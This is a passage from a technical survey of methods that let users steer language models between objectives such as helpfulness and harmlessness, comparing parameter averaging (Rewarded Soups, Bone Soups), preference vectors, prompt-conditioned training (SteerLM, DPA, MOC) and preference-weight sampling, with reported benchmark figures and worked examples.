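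Giving the harmlessness expert a negative weight raised helpfulness only up to a point. Moving the weights for the helpfulness and harmlessness experts from (1, 0) to (4, −3) raised the helpfulness score from 7.3 to 8.7 and lowered the harmlessness score from −8.3 to −13.8. At (5, −4), the helpfulness score fell to 7.5. Averaging the experts' parameters with the weights (5, −4) produced a model that repeated a single word.

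*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a related decoding method that doesn't need the user to weight the objectives. It treats decoding as a game against an opponent that picks the least favourable weights. This improves the score on the lowest-scoring objective, but users cannot choose their own balance between objectives.

### Testing the product against reinforcement learning

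Hamidieh and colleagues tested the token-by-token product more directly. They trained some small language models on single rewards and others on combinations of those rewards, then checked how well the product of the single-reward models, or experts, predicted the behavior of the models trained on combinations. On mathematics problems, with one expert for correct answers and one for response length, the product came within 1.3 percentage points of the accuracy of the model trained on both rewards, and within 15 tokens of its average length. The best single expert was off by up to 10 points or 88 tokens.

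When experts were trained on learned reward models, their product recovered between 78 and 108 per cent of the reward gained by training on the combination. In all 11 cases, the product was also closer in KL divergence to the trained policy than the reference model was. The product of experts trained offline on fixed pairs of responses did less well. It could match the target's reward after its strength was adjusted, but it was closer to the target policy than the reference model was in only 13 of 32 cases.

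The adjustment was necessary because the plain product stayed too close to the reference model, especially when it combined many rewards. The experts change the reference model in different directions, and these changes partly cancel when averaged. In the ideal case, the same cancellation occurs in the optimal policy. But some training recipes rescale the reward, so training on a combination moves the model about as far as training on a single reward. With these recipes, the plain product would give users with mixed preferences too weak a version of what they want. Scaling up the combined change raised the recovered share of the reward to between 83 and 100 per cent.

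### Averaging the parameters

Rewarded Soups, the parameter averaging that Rame and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the extra cost per token. All the experts start from the same model, and the user's weights set the average:

θ(w) = Σ_i w_i · θ_i.

Averaging the weights of separately trained models produces a single model of the usual size and speed. Developers can choose the coefficients by testing several averages on sample requests.

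A network's output is a highly non-linear function of its parameters, so there is no general reason for the average of two good networks to be good. Rame and colleagues rely on an empirical regularity called linear mode connectivity. Write R_k(θ) for the average score on objective k of the model with parameters θ. Connectivity holds if, for every objective k and all non-negative coefficients λ_i that sum to 1,

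R_k( Σ_i λ_i · θ_i ) ≥ Σ_i λ_i · R_k(θ_i).

When the experts' parameters are close, the model's predictions change almost linearly with the parameters, so averaging the parameters approximates averaging the predictions, which is what MOD does. Fine-tuning from a shared pre-trained model usually keeps the parameters close enough for this approximation to hold, but it does not hold for networks trained from scratch. Shi and colleagues note that the two methods are identical if the experts differ only in a final linear layer. In an image-captioning test, Rame and colleagues found that averaging predictions gave better results than averaging parameters but took twice as much compute to run.

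Connectivity alone does not close the coverage gap. The right-hand side of the inequality is the average score from picking an expert at random for each request, with probabilities λ_i. For any user, this average is no higher than the score of the single expert that suits them best. To conclude that averaging serves users whose preferences fall between those of the experts well, we need a second, stronger hypothesis, that the averaged models trace out the whole Pareto front.

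The original experiments mostly supported both hypotheses. For two summarisation tasks, Rame and colleagues compared averaged models with models trained separately for a range of weights. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so smaller values are better. Averaging scored 0.367 on news articles and 1.176 on Reddit posts, while separate training scored 0.340 and 1.186. With a simulated walking robot, a policy trained on equal weights did slightly better than any averaged model, but on image generation the averaged models did better than separately trained ones. Many of the other tests included only one separately trained model, at equal weights.

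### Why the average can miss the optimum

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with two parameters, here called s and t:

r₁ = −(s − 1)² − (t − 1)²

r₂ = −(s − 3)² − 4(t + 1)².

The experts' parameters are (1, 1) for the first reward and (3, −1) for the second. For a user who weights the rewards equally, the better expert scores −4. Averaging the two experts' parameters gives (2, 0), which scores −3.5, while the best parameters, (2, −0.6), score −2.6. Averaging therefore removes only about a third of the gap between the better expert and the best score.

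The average misses the optimum because it puts t halfway between the two experts' values. The second reward is four times as sensitive to t as the first, so a good compromise should put t closer to the second expert's value. If both rewards were equally sensitive to each parameter, the average would be optimal. Rame and colleagues prove only that averaging is near-optimal for quadratic rewards of this kind, with a bound on the loss.

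Raising the second expert's coefficient from 0.5 to 0.71 recovers most of the loss, bringing the merged model's score to −2.86. No weighted average of the two experts can recover the remaining 0.26, because the optimum is not on the line between them.

Both kinds of error can occur in language models. In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) found that setting the coefficients equal to the user's weights left up to 24.7 per cent of the attainable utility unused on a summarisation task. They found that the best coefficients also depend on the request, so one fixed average cannot suit both safe and risky requests. Using the same coefficients in every layer of the network further restricts the possible outcomes.

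Their own method keeps the experts fixed and adds a small network that sets the coefficients for each layer from the model's internal state. An evolutionary algorithm produces a set of these networks, and each user gets the one with the highest utility for their preference weights. In their experiments, this gave better hypervolume and utility than the other methods that let users set their weights. However, it again limits users to a finite set, so coverage depends on how many good networks the search has found.

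Shi and colleagues prove that under the KL penalty, too, there are rewards, networks and preferences for which no averaging coefficients give the optimal policy. Their theorem shows only that such cases exist, not how common they are or how much users lose. They also point out that reversing the signs of two of the parameter matrices in an attention layer leaves its output unchanged, but averaging the original with the reversed version sets those matrices to zero and destroys the layer's function. A shared starting model makes such mismatches unlikely.

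### Training the experts closer together

Bone Soups reduces the error by training each expert on a mixture of rewards. With two objectives, one expert might have the preference vector (0.7, 0.3) and the other (0.3, 0.7). For a user with weights w, the merging coefficients λ have to satisfy

0.7λ₁ + 0.3λ₂ = w₁

0.3λ₁ + 0.7λ₂ = w₂.

Since the user's weights sum to 1, the solution is λ₁ = (w₁ − 0.3)/0.4 and λ₂ = 1 − λ₁.

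| User's weights | Coefficient of the (0.7, 0.3) expert | Coefficient of the (0.3, 0.7) expert |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 1 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1.75 | −0.75 |

With more objectives, each expert's preference vector puts weight b on its main objective and divides the rest equally among the others. These vectors form the columns of a matrix B, and the coefficients are λ = B⁻¹w, where w is the vector of the user's weights. Rewarded Soups is the special case b = 1, so λ = w.

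In the example with two parameters, Xie and colleagues train the experts at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). The average of the experts' parameters is about (2, −0.58), which scores less than 0.001 below the best possible for equal weights. But users at the ends of the preference range depend on extrapolation. For a user who cares only about the first reward, the coefficients are 3 and −2, and the merged parameters are about (1, 0.06). This user loses 0.87, but would lose nothing with Rewarded Soups, which would give them their own expert. Moving the experts inwards therefore shifts the largest losses from the middle of the range to its ends.

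For two objectives with non-negative weights, setting b to about 0.71 minimizes the largest angle between a preference and the nearest trained one, at 22.5 degrees instead of 45, so b = 0.7 is a good compromise by this measure. Xie and colleagues choose b by running a fifth of the training with 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and keeping the value with the best hypervolume.

They compared the method with three others on tasks with a seven-billion-parameter model. The table gives the hypervolumes.

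| Method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Helpfulness and humour | Two summary scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 1.06 | 1.12 | 0.61 |
| MOD | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.62 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.45 | 0.66 | 1.23 |
| Bone Soups | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.12 |

Bone Soups also had the highest inner product on both assistant tasks. Rewards-in-Context had the largest hypervolume on summaries but followed the stated weights less reliably. Part of Bone Soups' gain may come from an extra step, in which Xie and colleagues move the merged parameters a further 10 to 50 per cent away from the starting model.

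On a question-answering task with three objectives, models trained separately for each preference produced a Pareto front that dominated the Rewarded Soups front, which is direct evidence that plain averaging can fall short for preferences between those of the experts. The Bone Soups front dominated both, so the separately trained models had not reached their own optima either. The merging coefficients also mattered. When Xie and colleagues merged the Bone Soups experts using the user's preference weights directly, factual accuracy and completeness were worse than with Rewarded Soups.

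### Adding and subtracting changes

Preference Vector, a 2025 method, lets users set the strength of each objective separately. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, train two models for each objective with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. One model learns to favour the preferred response in each pair, and the other learns from the same pairs with the labels swapped. The difference between their parameters is the objective's vector:

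φ_i = θ_i⁺ − θ_i⁻.

To serve a user, the system adds the vectors to the starting model's parameters:

θ = θ_base + Σ_i η_i · φ_i.

The strengths η_i do not have to sum to 1 and can be negative. Doubling all of them keeps the balance between objectives but moves the model further from its starting point, much like weakening the drift penalty. Adding an objective takes only two more training runs.

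Liang and colleagues found that training on the original labels and training on swapped labels change the parameters in roughly opposite directions, with cosines between −0.47 and −0.71. A cosine of −1 would mean exactly opposite, in which case the second model would add nothing. On an eight-billion-parameter model, using both changes instead of only the first raised the harmlessness score from 1.3 to 3.3 and the helpfulness score from 1.5 to 2.0. This comparison does not isolate the value of the second model, because part of the gain may come from taking a bigger step. If the two changes are equally large, their difference is about 1.85 times as long as either.

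Preference Vector was more helpful than Rewarded Soups on the same model (2.0 against 1.8) but less harmless (3.3 against 5.6). It refused 10 per cent of innocent questions, while Rewarded Soups refused 19 per cent. People who ranked the answers also found Preference Vector more helpful and slightly less harmless. Each method was tested at only one setting, so the results don't show that either is better overall. Preference Vector took four hours to train and Rewarded Soups took 31, mainly because Preference Vector uses DPO instead of reinforcement learning.

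The vectors interfere with one another. On a three-billion-parameter model, Liang and colleagues added vectors for honesty and for emotionally supportive counselling to the original two. All four scores were above the starting model's, but helpfulness fell from 1.4 to 1.0 and harmlessness from 3.6 to 2.7. They found no principled way to choose the vectors' strengths, and set each to 1 after testing several values.

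The four methods need different amounts of training and computation for M objectives:

| Method | Training runs | Model passes per token | What the experts must share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | M | M | Vocabulary |
| Rewarded Soups | M | 1 | Architecture and starting model |
| Bone Soups | M, plus short trials to choose b | 1 | Architecture and starting model |
| Preference Vector | 2M | 1 | Architecture and starting model |

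### Comparisons with models trained on the mixtures

*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) presents LambdaMix, a method that trains the mixtures themselves. LambdaMix has one low-rank adapter per objective and combines them in proportion to the user's preference weights, as Rewarded Soups does, but it trains the adapters together. For each training preference, the mixed model generates the responses, and the rewards are combined using the same weights.

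LambdaMix had a larger hypervolume than every merging method tested, including plain averaging and Preference Vector, on all four base models. This was true for both tasks, which were balancing helpfulness with harmlessness and solving mathematics problems while following formatting instructions. On the first task with a nine-billion-parameter model, its hypervolume was 0.87, and no other method exceeded 0.78. Training it took 32,000 sampled responses, half as many as training two separate experts, and it stored the same number of adapter parameters as plain averaging.

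The advantage over merging was less consistent on a third task, rewriting comments to hide personal details while keeping the wording. Plain averaging remained competitive at some balances of the objectives. In a recent comparison, Lee and colleagues found Bone Soups about as good as their conditioned model for humour and helpfulness, although its results were sensitive to b.

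## Giving one model the preference as an input

A conditioned model receives the preference along with the request. Unlike merging methods, it has no fixed rule for handling preferences that fall between the trained ones, so it has to generalise from those it was trained on.

### What the model has to learn

The policies it should imitate change with the weights in a simple way. By the formula for the penalised optimum π_w, the relative probability of two responses y and y′ satisfies

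log( π_w(y | x) / π_w(y′ | x) ) = log( π_ref(y | x) / π_ref(y′ | x) ) + w·( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ) / β.

The right-hand side is a straight line in w. Take the two-sentence summary A and the one-paragraph summary B of *Romeo and Juliet*, with β = 1. The logarithm for A against B is 0.11 at weights (0.2, 0.8) and −1.69 at (0.5, 0.5). At (0.35, 0.65), halfway between those weights, it is −0.79, halfway between those values. A model that had learned the two trained settings and followed a straight line between them would serve the user in the middle with no loss. Extending the line past either end would also give the right values.

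Training doesn't force the model to follow that line. A network could treat "0.2" and "0.5" as two unrelated labels, perform perfectly on both, and behave arbitrarily at 0.35. To handle new preferences, it has to learn that the input is a quantity and which quality each number refers to. It also has to learn how far to shift its answer for each request. The weight on harmlessness should matter a great deal for a question about mixing cleaning products and hardly at all for one about yogurt.

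### Target scores in the prompt

SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids reinforcement learning. As *HelpSteer* (2023) describes it, developers train a model to predict a response's scores on several attributes and use it to label a large set of existing responses. They then fine-tune a language model to produce each response given the request and that response's scores. At inference time, the user specifies the scores they want. The model learns from examples what responses with given scores look like, but training doesn't reward it for matching the requested scores.

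*HelpSteer2* (2024) points out this weakness and describes a second version, SteerLM 2.0. The model samples several responses y to a request x with stated scores a, and further training moves its probabilities towards the ideal distribution P(y | a, x). By Bayes' rule, this distribution is proportional to P(a | x, y) times P(y | x). A reward model estimates the first factor, and the second is the probability of the response without stated scores.

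Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, also write scores into the prompt, but they try to reach the Pareto front. They rescale each reward to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, round it to one decimal place and fine-tune on the labelled responses. Few existing responses score high on both objectives, so they add an online stage. The model receives targets with every objective set to its maximum except one, which is random. They then discard any response whose scores all fall below a threshold, such as the 70th percentile for each objective, and continue fine-tuning on the rest.

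The method needs a rule to convert a user's weights into target scores. With N objectives, Yang and colleagues set the target to the maximum for any weight of at least 1/N, and to a fraction N·w_i of the objective's range for a smaller weight w_i. On a scale from 0 to 10, a user with weights (0.3, 0.7) gets the targets (6, 10), and a user with equal weights gets (10, 10). They found that this rule worked better than using the weight itself as the fraction, which would put the target for a weight of 0.3 at 30 per cent of the way up the range.

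With three objectives, this rule can give users with different preferences identical prompts. Users with weights (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.4, 0.6, 0) both get maximum targets on the first two objectives and the minimum on the third. Yang and colleagues also tested a rule that sets each target in proportion to the corresponding component of the user's preference direction, which gives these two users different prompts. With two objectives, it performed about as well as the original rule.

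On an assistant task, training one model this way with two online rounds took 153 GPU hours, compared with 623 for two single-objective experts and 1,477 for five separately trained models. It also had the best Pareto fronts of the three in these experiments, but later comparisons, including the re-scoring by Lee and colleagues, have been less favourable.

### Targets that no response can reach

SteerLM is trained only on combinations of scores that a real response to the request achieved, but a user can ask for any combination. Wang and colleagues give the example of asking for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1. Such a summary may not exist, and if it doesn't, the training data don't determine what the model should write. Its summary might be less helpful than requested, longer than requested, or both.

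Users cannot easily avoid setting targets that no response can meet, because the achievable scores depend on the request. For example, a very short answer can be fully helpful when the user asks for the capital of France. Weights do not have this problem, since some response always has the highest weighted score. None of the four invented summaries matches the target (9, 9) on helpfulness and brevity, but the one-paragraph summary scores highest under equal weights.

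The ambitious rule in *Rewards-in-Context* deliberately uses targets such as (10, 10), which are usually out of reach when two objectives conflict. These targets gave better results than modest ones. One likely reason is that the model's scores rose with the scores in the prompt, so a high target improved the answer even when the answer fell short of it. But when the target is out of reach, the division of the shortfall between the objectives depends on how the model happened to generalise rather than on the user's weights.

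Targets have one advantage over weights. A model conditioned on (4, 4), the scores of the guarded answer about cleaning products, could produce that answer even though no weighted sum selects it.

### Directional Preference Alignment

Wang and colleagues put the preference weights in the prompt. Their method, Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), starts with a reward model, which they built by adding a linear output layer to the language model Mistral-7B. They trained it on two collections of rated responses, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, to predict ten attributes on a scale from 0 to 100. DPA's helpfulness score is the average of four UltraFeedback attributes: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Its verbosity score comes from HelpSteer. Wang's model card for the reward model includes one sample response. Converted to HelpSteer's scale of 0 to 4, the predictions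 for that response are 2.9 for HelpSteer's own helpfulness attribute and 1.3 for verbosity, while the annotators gave 3 and 2.

Each round of training has four steps:

1. For every request, draw five preference directions at random.
2. Generate 16 responses for each direction, with the direction stated in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the request.
3. Score the responses by v·r, keep the best of the 16 and discard the other 15.
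4. Fine-tune the model to produce the kept response when it receives that request and that direction.

The team ran four rounds at about 60 GPU hours each. The starting model could not follow instructions, so a SteerLM model wrote the responses for the first round, 80 per request. Each round fine-tuned the original starting model on the half of the requests that the previous round had not used, so the model never generated training responses for requests it had already learned from. About 15 per cent of the fine-tuning data were original UltraFeedback responses, included to keep the model from losing other abilities.

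Wang and colleagues sampled directions only from angles between −45 and 0 degrees, where 0 is pure helpfulness and −45 weights helpfulness and brevity equally. They left out positive angles because the helpfulness and verbosity rewards rise together, so training for helpfulness alone already makes a model wordier. Half of UltraFeedback has about 32,000 requests, so a round samples about 160,000 directions. This covers the range densely, but the range is only an eighth of the circle. It excludes users who want longer answers for their own sake or who care more about brevity than helpfulness.

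The description of the evaluation doesn't match this range. The paper describes testing ten evenly spread directions from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), or from 0 to +45 degrees. If this is correct, all but the first direction are outside the trained range, and the results measure extrapolation to users who want more words. It is more likely that a minus sign is missing. RLHFlow's card for the trained model recommends helpfulness weights from 71 to 100 (out of 100), which fits either sign, but its worked example uses −15 degrees, with weights of 97 on helpfulness and −26 on verbosity. The card doesn't list the directions used in the evaluation, so it can't confirm this.

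When scored by the reward model used in training, DPA had a better front than SteerLM and than Zephyr-β, which was trained from the same starting point with direct preference optimisation. Each round of DPA training improved on the one before. The SteerLM baseline received targets chosen from the best helpfulness scores in the whole dataset, so some may have been unreachable for individual requests. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 requests judged by GPT-4-turbo, DPA still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with Zephyr-β. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4-turbo's judgements reflect different criteria from their reward model's scores.

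### Multi-Objective Control

He and colleagues also put weights in the prompt, but their method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), uses reinforcement learning and a finite training set, which for two objectives is the usual grid of eleven preference vectors. For each request, the algorithm draws one of them, writes its numbers in front of the request, generates a response and scores it. The update then maximises

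c₁ · w·J − c₂ · max( MSE(R, w) − φ, 0 ).

The first term is the usual weighted sum of the objectives. In the second term, R is the average reward vector after rescaling, and MSE is the mean squared difference between its components and the user's weights. This term pulls the rewards towards the weights until the MSE falls below φ, which was 0.1. The coefficients c₁ and c₂ are non-negative and sum to 1. At each step, the algorithm chooses them to make the combined gradient as short as possible, a standard way of finding a direction that improves both terms when one exists. Doing this exactly would need extra passes through the network, so He and colleagues minimise an upper bound that takes less computation. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on a single GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory.

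The table compares the hypervolumes of MOC and Rewards-in-Context on the four random sets of unseen preferences, with (−3, −3) as the reference point.

| Random set | Humour and helpfulness: MOC | Humour and helpfulness: Rewards-in-Context | Harmlessness and helpfulness: MOC | Harmlessness and helpfulness: Rewards-in-Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0 | 16.7 | 15.0 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 19.7 | 16.3 | 14.1 | 10.4 |
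| 3 | 17.4 | 16.3 | 13.3 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 19.0 | 16.6 | 15.6 | 9.7 |

MOC's advantage ranges from 2 to 21 per cent on humour and from 35 to 60 per cent on harmlessness. MOC also had a Kendall's tau of 1 on every set, while Rewards-in-Context scored between 0.6 and 1. The Rewards-in-Context scores are all multiples of 0.2, as sets of five preferences would produce, so a score of 0.8 means one pair was out of order. In the outcome plots, MOC is ahead for most preferences but not all.

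These tests involve only short interpolations, and average scores can hide poor individual answers. In one published example, a user asks how to get close to a crocodile. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model suggests approaching slowly or distracting it with food. With all the weight on humour, it recommends a really big hat. At equal weights, which was one of the trained settings, it offers video-game enchantments and an invented word, an answer that is neither useful nor especially funny.

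### Matching the weights or maximising the weighted sum

The two terms in the MOC objective can conflict, as a toy problem from the same paper shows. An agent has 200 steps in which to fish or gather wood, and each attempt succeeds half the time. However it divides its time, the expected totals add up to 100, so the Pareto front is the straight line from (100, 0) to (0, 100). He and colleagues trained one MOC policy on nine weightings and found that its outcomes lay on the line, close to the proportions in the weights. They also trained a separate policy on the weighted sum for each weighting, and those policies mostly pursued one resource and neglected the other.

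Pursuing only one resource is the correct solution to the problem those policies had to solve, though He and colleagues present it as a failure to follow the preferences. The table compares the two aims.

| Weight on wood | Outcome that matches the weights (wood, fish) | Its weighted score | Best possible weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (50, 50) | 50 | 50 |
| 0.6 | (60, 40) | 52 | 60 |
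| 0.75 | (75, 25) | 62.5 | 75 |
| 0.9 | (90, 10) | 82 | 90 |

Under MOC, a user who values each unit of wood at 0.75 and each unit of fish at 0.25 loses a sixth of the attainable score. MOC does give a user who wants three times as much wood as fish exactly that ratio, but that user's utility is not a weighted sum. On this front, collecting wood and fish in the same ratio as the weights maximizes w₁·log(wood) + w₂·log(fish), a utility in which each extra fish is worth less than the last.

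The shape of the front determines whether the two aims conflict. On the quarter circle from earlier, the outcome with the highest weighted sum for a given direction lies in that direction, so matching and maximising agree. They disagree most when the front is straight or nearly straight.

For language models, the scale of the rewards causes another problem. He and colleagues rescale each reward to (r − mean)/(2·standard deviation) + 1, using running averages, so an average response scores 1 on every objective. But the weights, which serve as the matching targets, lie between 0 and 1. For a user with equal weights, the target of 0.5 is one standard deviation below average on both objectives. For a user who cares only about helpfulness, the targets are average helpfulness and harmlessness two standard deviations below average, although this user gains nothing from a more harmful answer. The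 matching term puts the objectives in the right order but sets their levels too low, so the weighted-sum term has to raise them.

An experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, another language model, shows that MOC still needs both terms.

| Training objective | Hypervolume | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 10.9 | 0.96 |
| Weighted sum only | 6.3 | 0.56 |
| Matching only | 1.9 | 0.02 |

The matching term is meant to make the model follow the weights, but used alone it gave no control. This is evidence against a simple split in which the weighted sum supplies quality and the matching term supplies control. The matching term may mainly keep the outcomes for different weights apart while the weighted sum improves them. A matching term is not the only way to keep them apart, since Lee and colleagues trained a conditioned model without one that responded clearly to its weights.

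### Whether models read the numbers

A weight in a prompt is text, so the model receives "0.49" and "0.5" as different strings of tokens. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *UC-MOA* that this is a weakness of numeric conditioning. To use a target such as 0.7 for helpfulness, they say, a model has to judge which responses are numerically closest to it, and language models are often poor at such fine comparisons.

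Their alternative uses labels instead of numbers. They train a library of ten small neural networks, each of which turns a reward vector into a utility that never falls when a reward rises. A diversity loss keeps the ten functions different. For every training response, they find the function that ranks it highest relative to the other responses and add that function's label to the prompt. The language model learns what responses with each label look like. A user can choose a label by giving a preference vector or by scoring a few sample answers. If the user scores answers, the system picks the function that best reproduces the scores.

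In a blind comparison, twelve people judged five pairs of answers and preferred this method to Rewards-in-Context in 46 of 60 votes. Every request asked for a mix of humour and practical advice, so the study tested the quality of balanced answers rather than how well the method responds to different preferences. Five pairs are also too few to generalise to other requests. Separately, Cheng and colleagues put the label of the ninth function in the prompt, and the responses averaged 0.68 on that function and between 0.49 and 0.58 on the other nine. This is encouraging, but it covers only one label and includes no comparison with scores on the ninth function under the other labels.

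None of these tests isolates the effect of replacing numbers with labels. The method also uses curved utility functions and its own way of labelling data, and either could explain the improvement over Rewards-in-Context. When Cheng and colleagues used labels for linear functions instead, the results were still good but somewhat worse, so at least part of the gain comes from the curved functions.

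Labels also do not allow interpolation, so the system offers only ten behaviours and assigns each user to one. Ten may be enough for two objectives, since five functions gave a slightly narrower front than ten, and fifteen were no better. More objectives would require more labels.

The MOC experiment with Qwen is better evidence about how models handle numbers, because the three versions had the same prompts and differed only in the training objective. The eleven test preferences form 55 pairs, and the scores correspond to 1 pair in the wrong order for the full objective, 12 for the weighted sum alone and 27 for matching alone. The same model can follow the same numbers almost perfectly or not at all, depending on what training rewarded. So when a conditioned model does not respond to its preference weights, as happened with the re-implementation of MO-ODPO by Lee and colleagues, the training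 objective could also be the cause, not only poor arithmetic.

Control gets weaker with more objectives. With three, tau averaged 0.66 for MOC and 0.33 for Rewards-in-Context. The rule Rewards-in-Context uses to convert weights to targets may partly explain its lower figure. If He and colleagues used the default rule, every weight from 1/3 to 1 produced the same target for its objective, so the prompt did not show which users in that range cared more about that objective.

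### Weights inside the network

Some methods skip the text and let the weights change the network's parameters directly. *Panacea* does this with a form of low-rank adapter. A full adapter for a seven-billion-parameter model can have 20 million parameters, too many to generate afresh for each user, so the preference controls only a few numbers in each layer. A layer's parameter matrix becomes

W(w) = W₀ + Σ_i σ_i · p_i q_iᵀ + s · Σ_j w_j · a_j b_jᵀ.

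W₀ is the original, fixed matrix. The first sum is a learned change that all users share. In the second sum, each objective j has its own pair of learned vectors, a_j and b_j. The layer adds their product, a matrix, in proportion to the user's weight w_j. A factor s, learned separately for every matrix, scales these weights because the other coefficients (the σ_i) are typically between 0.00001 and 0.01, and unscaled weights would overwhelm them. At each training step, the algorithm draws a random preference vector, inserts it in every layer and improves the combined score for that preference.

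Since the weights sum to 1, W(w) is the weighted average of the matrices that the formula gives for the single-objective users. Panacea therefore averages the parameters of one expert per objective, as Rewarded Soups does. Panacea's experts differ only slightly from one another, and training adjusts them so that their mixtures work well, whereas Rewarded Soups never tests a mixture during training. Panacea is still restricted to averages, so, as with Bone Soups, improving results for users in the middle of the preference range may worsen them for users at the ends.

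This design guarantees that a small change in the preference weights makes a small change in the parameters, so the model's probabilities change continuously. Putting the weights in a prompt doesn't guarantee this. But continuity doesn't make the answers right. *Panacea* proves that the method recovers the whole Pareto front, but one assumption of the proof is that the model can reach the maximum of the combined score for every preference vector, which rules out a coverage gap in advance.

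Conditional Language Policy (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) is a more general framework of this type. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), it feeds the reward weights into the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. It trains on weighted sums of the rewards. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *PARM* that the method uses k + 1 sets of parameters for k objectives and merges them into one model for each user.

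PARM itself leaves the language model untouched and conditions a smaller model that guides it. The smaller model is an autoregressive reward model, which scores each possible next token instead of waiting for the finished response. The system then picks tokens with probability proportional to

π_base(token) · π_guide(token; w)^(1/β).

Here π_base is the frozen language model and π_guide is the reward model, adjusted for the user's weights. An earlier method, GenARM, trained a separate reward model for each objective and combined their scores, so k objectives needed k extra model passes per token, whereas PARM needs only one. Lin and colleagues also argue that separately trained reward models can conflict when combined, because each is trained without the others. In their experiments, PARM's answers matched the preferences better than GenARM's.

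PARM's adapter is more flexible than Panacea's. It has the form B·M(w)·A, where A and B are low-rank matrices and M(w) is a small square matrix. With rank r, M(w) can set the strength of r² combinations of learned directions, while an ordinary adapter has only r. This lets the models for single-objective users differ in more complicated ways, but the parameters for a mixed preference are still a weighted average of theirs, because a single linear layer computes the part of M(w) that depends on the preference.

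The practical advantage is that only the smaller model needs training. Lin and colleagues used a guide with seven billion parameters to steer a frozen model with 65 billion, so a developer could add adjustable preferences to a large model without retraining it.

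## Choosing which preferences to train on

Developers who train a conditioned model have to decide how often each preference comes up in training. Most draw a new preference vector for every request from a fixed distribution p over the whole preference space. Training then maximises

average over w drawn from p of w·J(w).

The choice of the preference distribution p matters because all preferences share the same parameters and a limited number of updates. How well the model learns a region of preferences depends on how often training preferences are sampled from that region and how hard it is to learn. If one set of parameters could give every user their best attainable score, the choice of p would hardly matter, because those parameters would maximise the average score under any distribution.

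### How an average can neglect a region

Lee and colleagues state the problem as a lemma. They divide the preference space into regions A and B, where B has probability ε, and suppose that training can reach two policies. The balanced policy scores u for everyone in A and v for everyone in B, with v no higher than u. The lopsided policy scores Δ more in A and Δ less in B. Its average is higher by (1 − 2ε)Δ, so maximising the average selects it whenever ε is below a half, even though its lowest score is lower by Δ. The earlier example, in which 90 per cent of users score 0.8 and the rest score 0.5, has u = 0.7, v = 0.6, Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1. The lemma assumes that raising scores in A lowers them in B, and it does not show how often this happens in language models.

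A region can also be undertrained because the run is too short. *Conditioned Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) trained small summarisation models on weights drawn from the whole range. The model that received the weights in its prompt took 60,000 training steps to respond clearly to them, while models that combined separate parameters for each reward took 10,000.

The drift penalty can slow learning further. The part of a model's behaviour that is the same for all preferences is trained on each objective at its average weight, which is one half when there are two objectives. An expert is trained on its single objective at full weight, so the same β restrains the shared part of a conditioned model twice as strongly. Lee and colleagues propose dividing β by the number of objectives, a correction that is exact only for a model whose behaviour doesn't depend on the preferences.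 It improved the fronts in their experiments, but those runs also allowed more total drift, which may explain part of the gain.

### The Dirichlet distribution

The usual choice for p is the Dirichlet distribution. It has a positive concentration α_i for each objective, and its density at w is proportional to the product of the terms w_i^(α_i − 1). The average weight on objective i is α_i divided by the sum of all the concentrations. With two objectives and equal concentrations, the draws are spread as follows.

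| Both concentrations | One weight below 0.1 | Both weights between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 47% |

A concentration of 1 makes all preferences equally likely, lower values favour the ends of the range, and higher values favour the middle. In a run with 30,000 draws, a concentration of 0.5 produces about 12,300 preferences that give one objective less than a tenth of the weight, while a concentration of 5 produces about 50. The formal coverage gap is empty in all three cases.

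### The best concentration depends on the task

In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) introduce MO-ODPO, the method that Lee and colleagues later failed to reproduce. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw weights from a Dirichlet distribution with equal concentrations and round them to one decimal place.
2. Write the weights in front of a request and sample two responses.
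3. Score both responses on every objective, with the rewards scaled to run roughly from 0 to 1, and calculate the weighted sums.
4. Update the model with DPO, treating the response with the higher sum as the preferred one.

The team trained PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model, on two tasks. On HH-RLHF, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, a concentration of 1.0 worked best. At lower values, the model could give helpful answers or harmless ones but not balance the two. On summaries of Reddit posts, with rewards for overall quality and factual consistency, 0.7 worked best, and higher values made the responses cluster around a single point on the front.

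Low concentrations may fail because they give the model little practice with balanced preferences, and high concentrations may fail because they make most of the training weights so similar that the model can do well without using them. Which problem is worse probably depends on how much the best answer changes with the weights, and a developer does not know that before training.

With the chosen concentrations, the MO-ODPO front dominated those of Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context and a prompt-conditioned model trained with reinforcement learning. Gupta and colleagues still list better sampling of the weights as future work.

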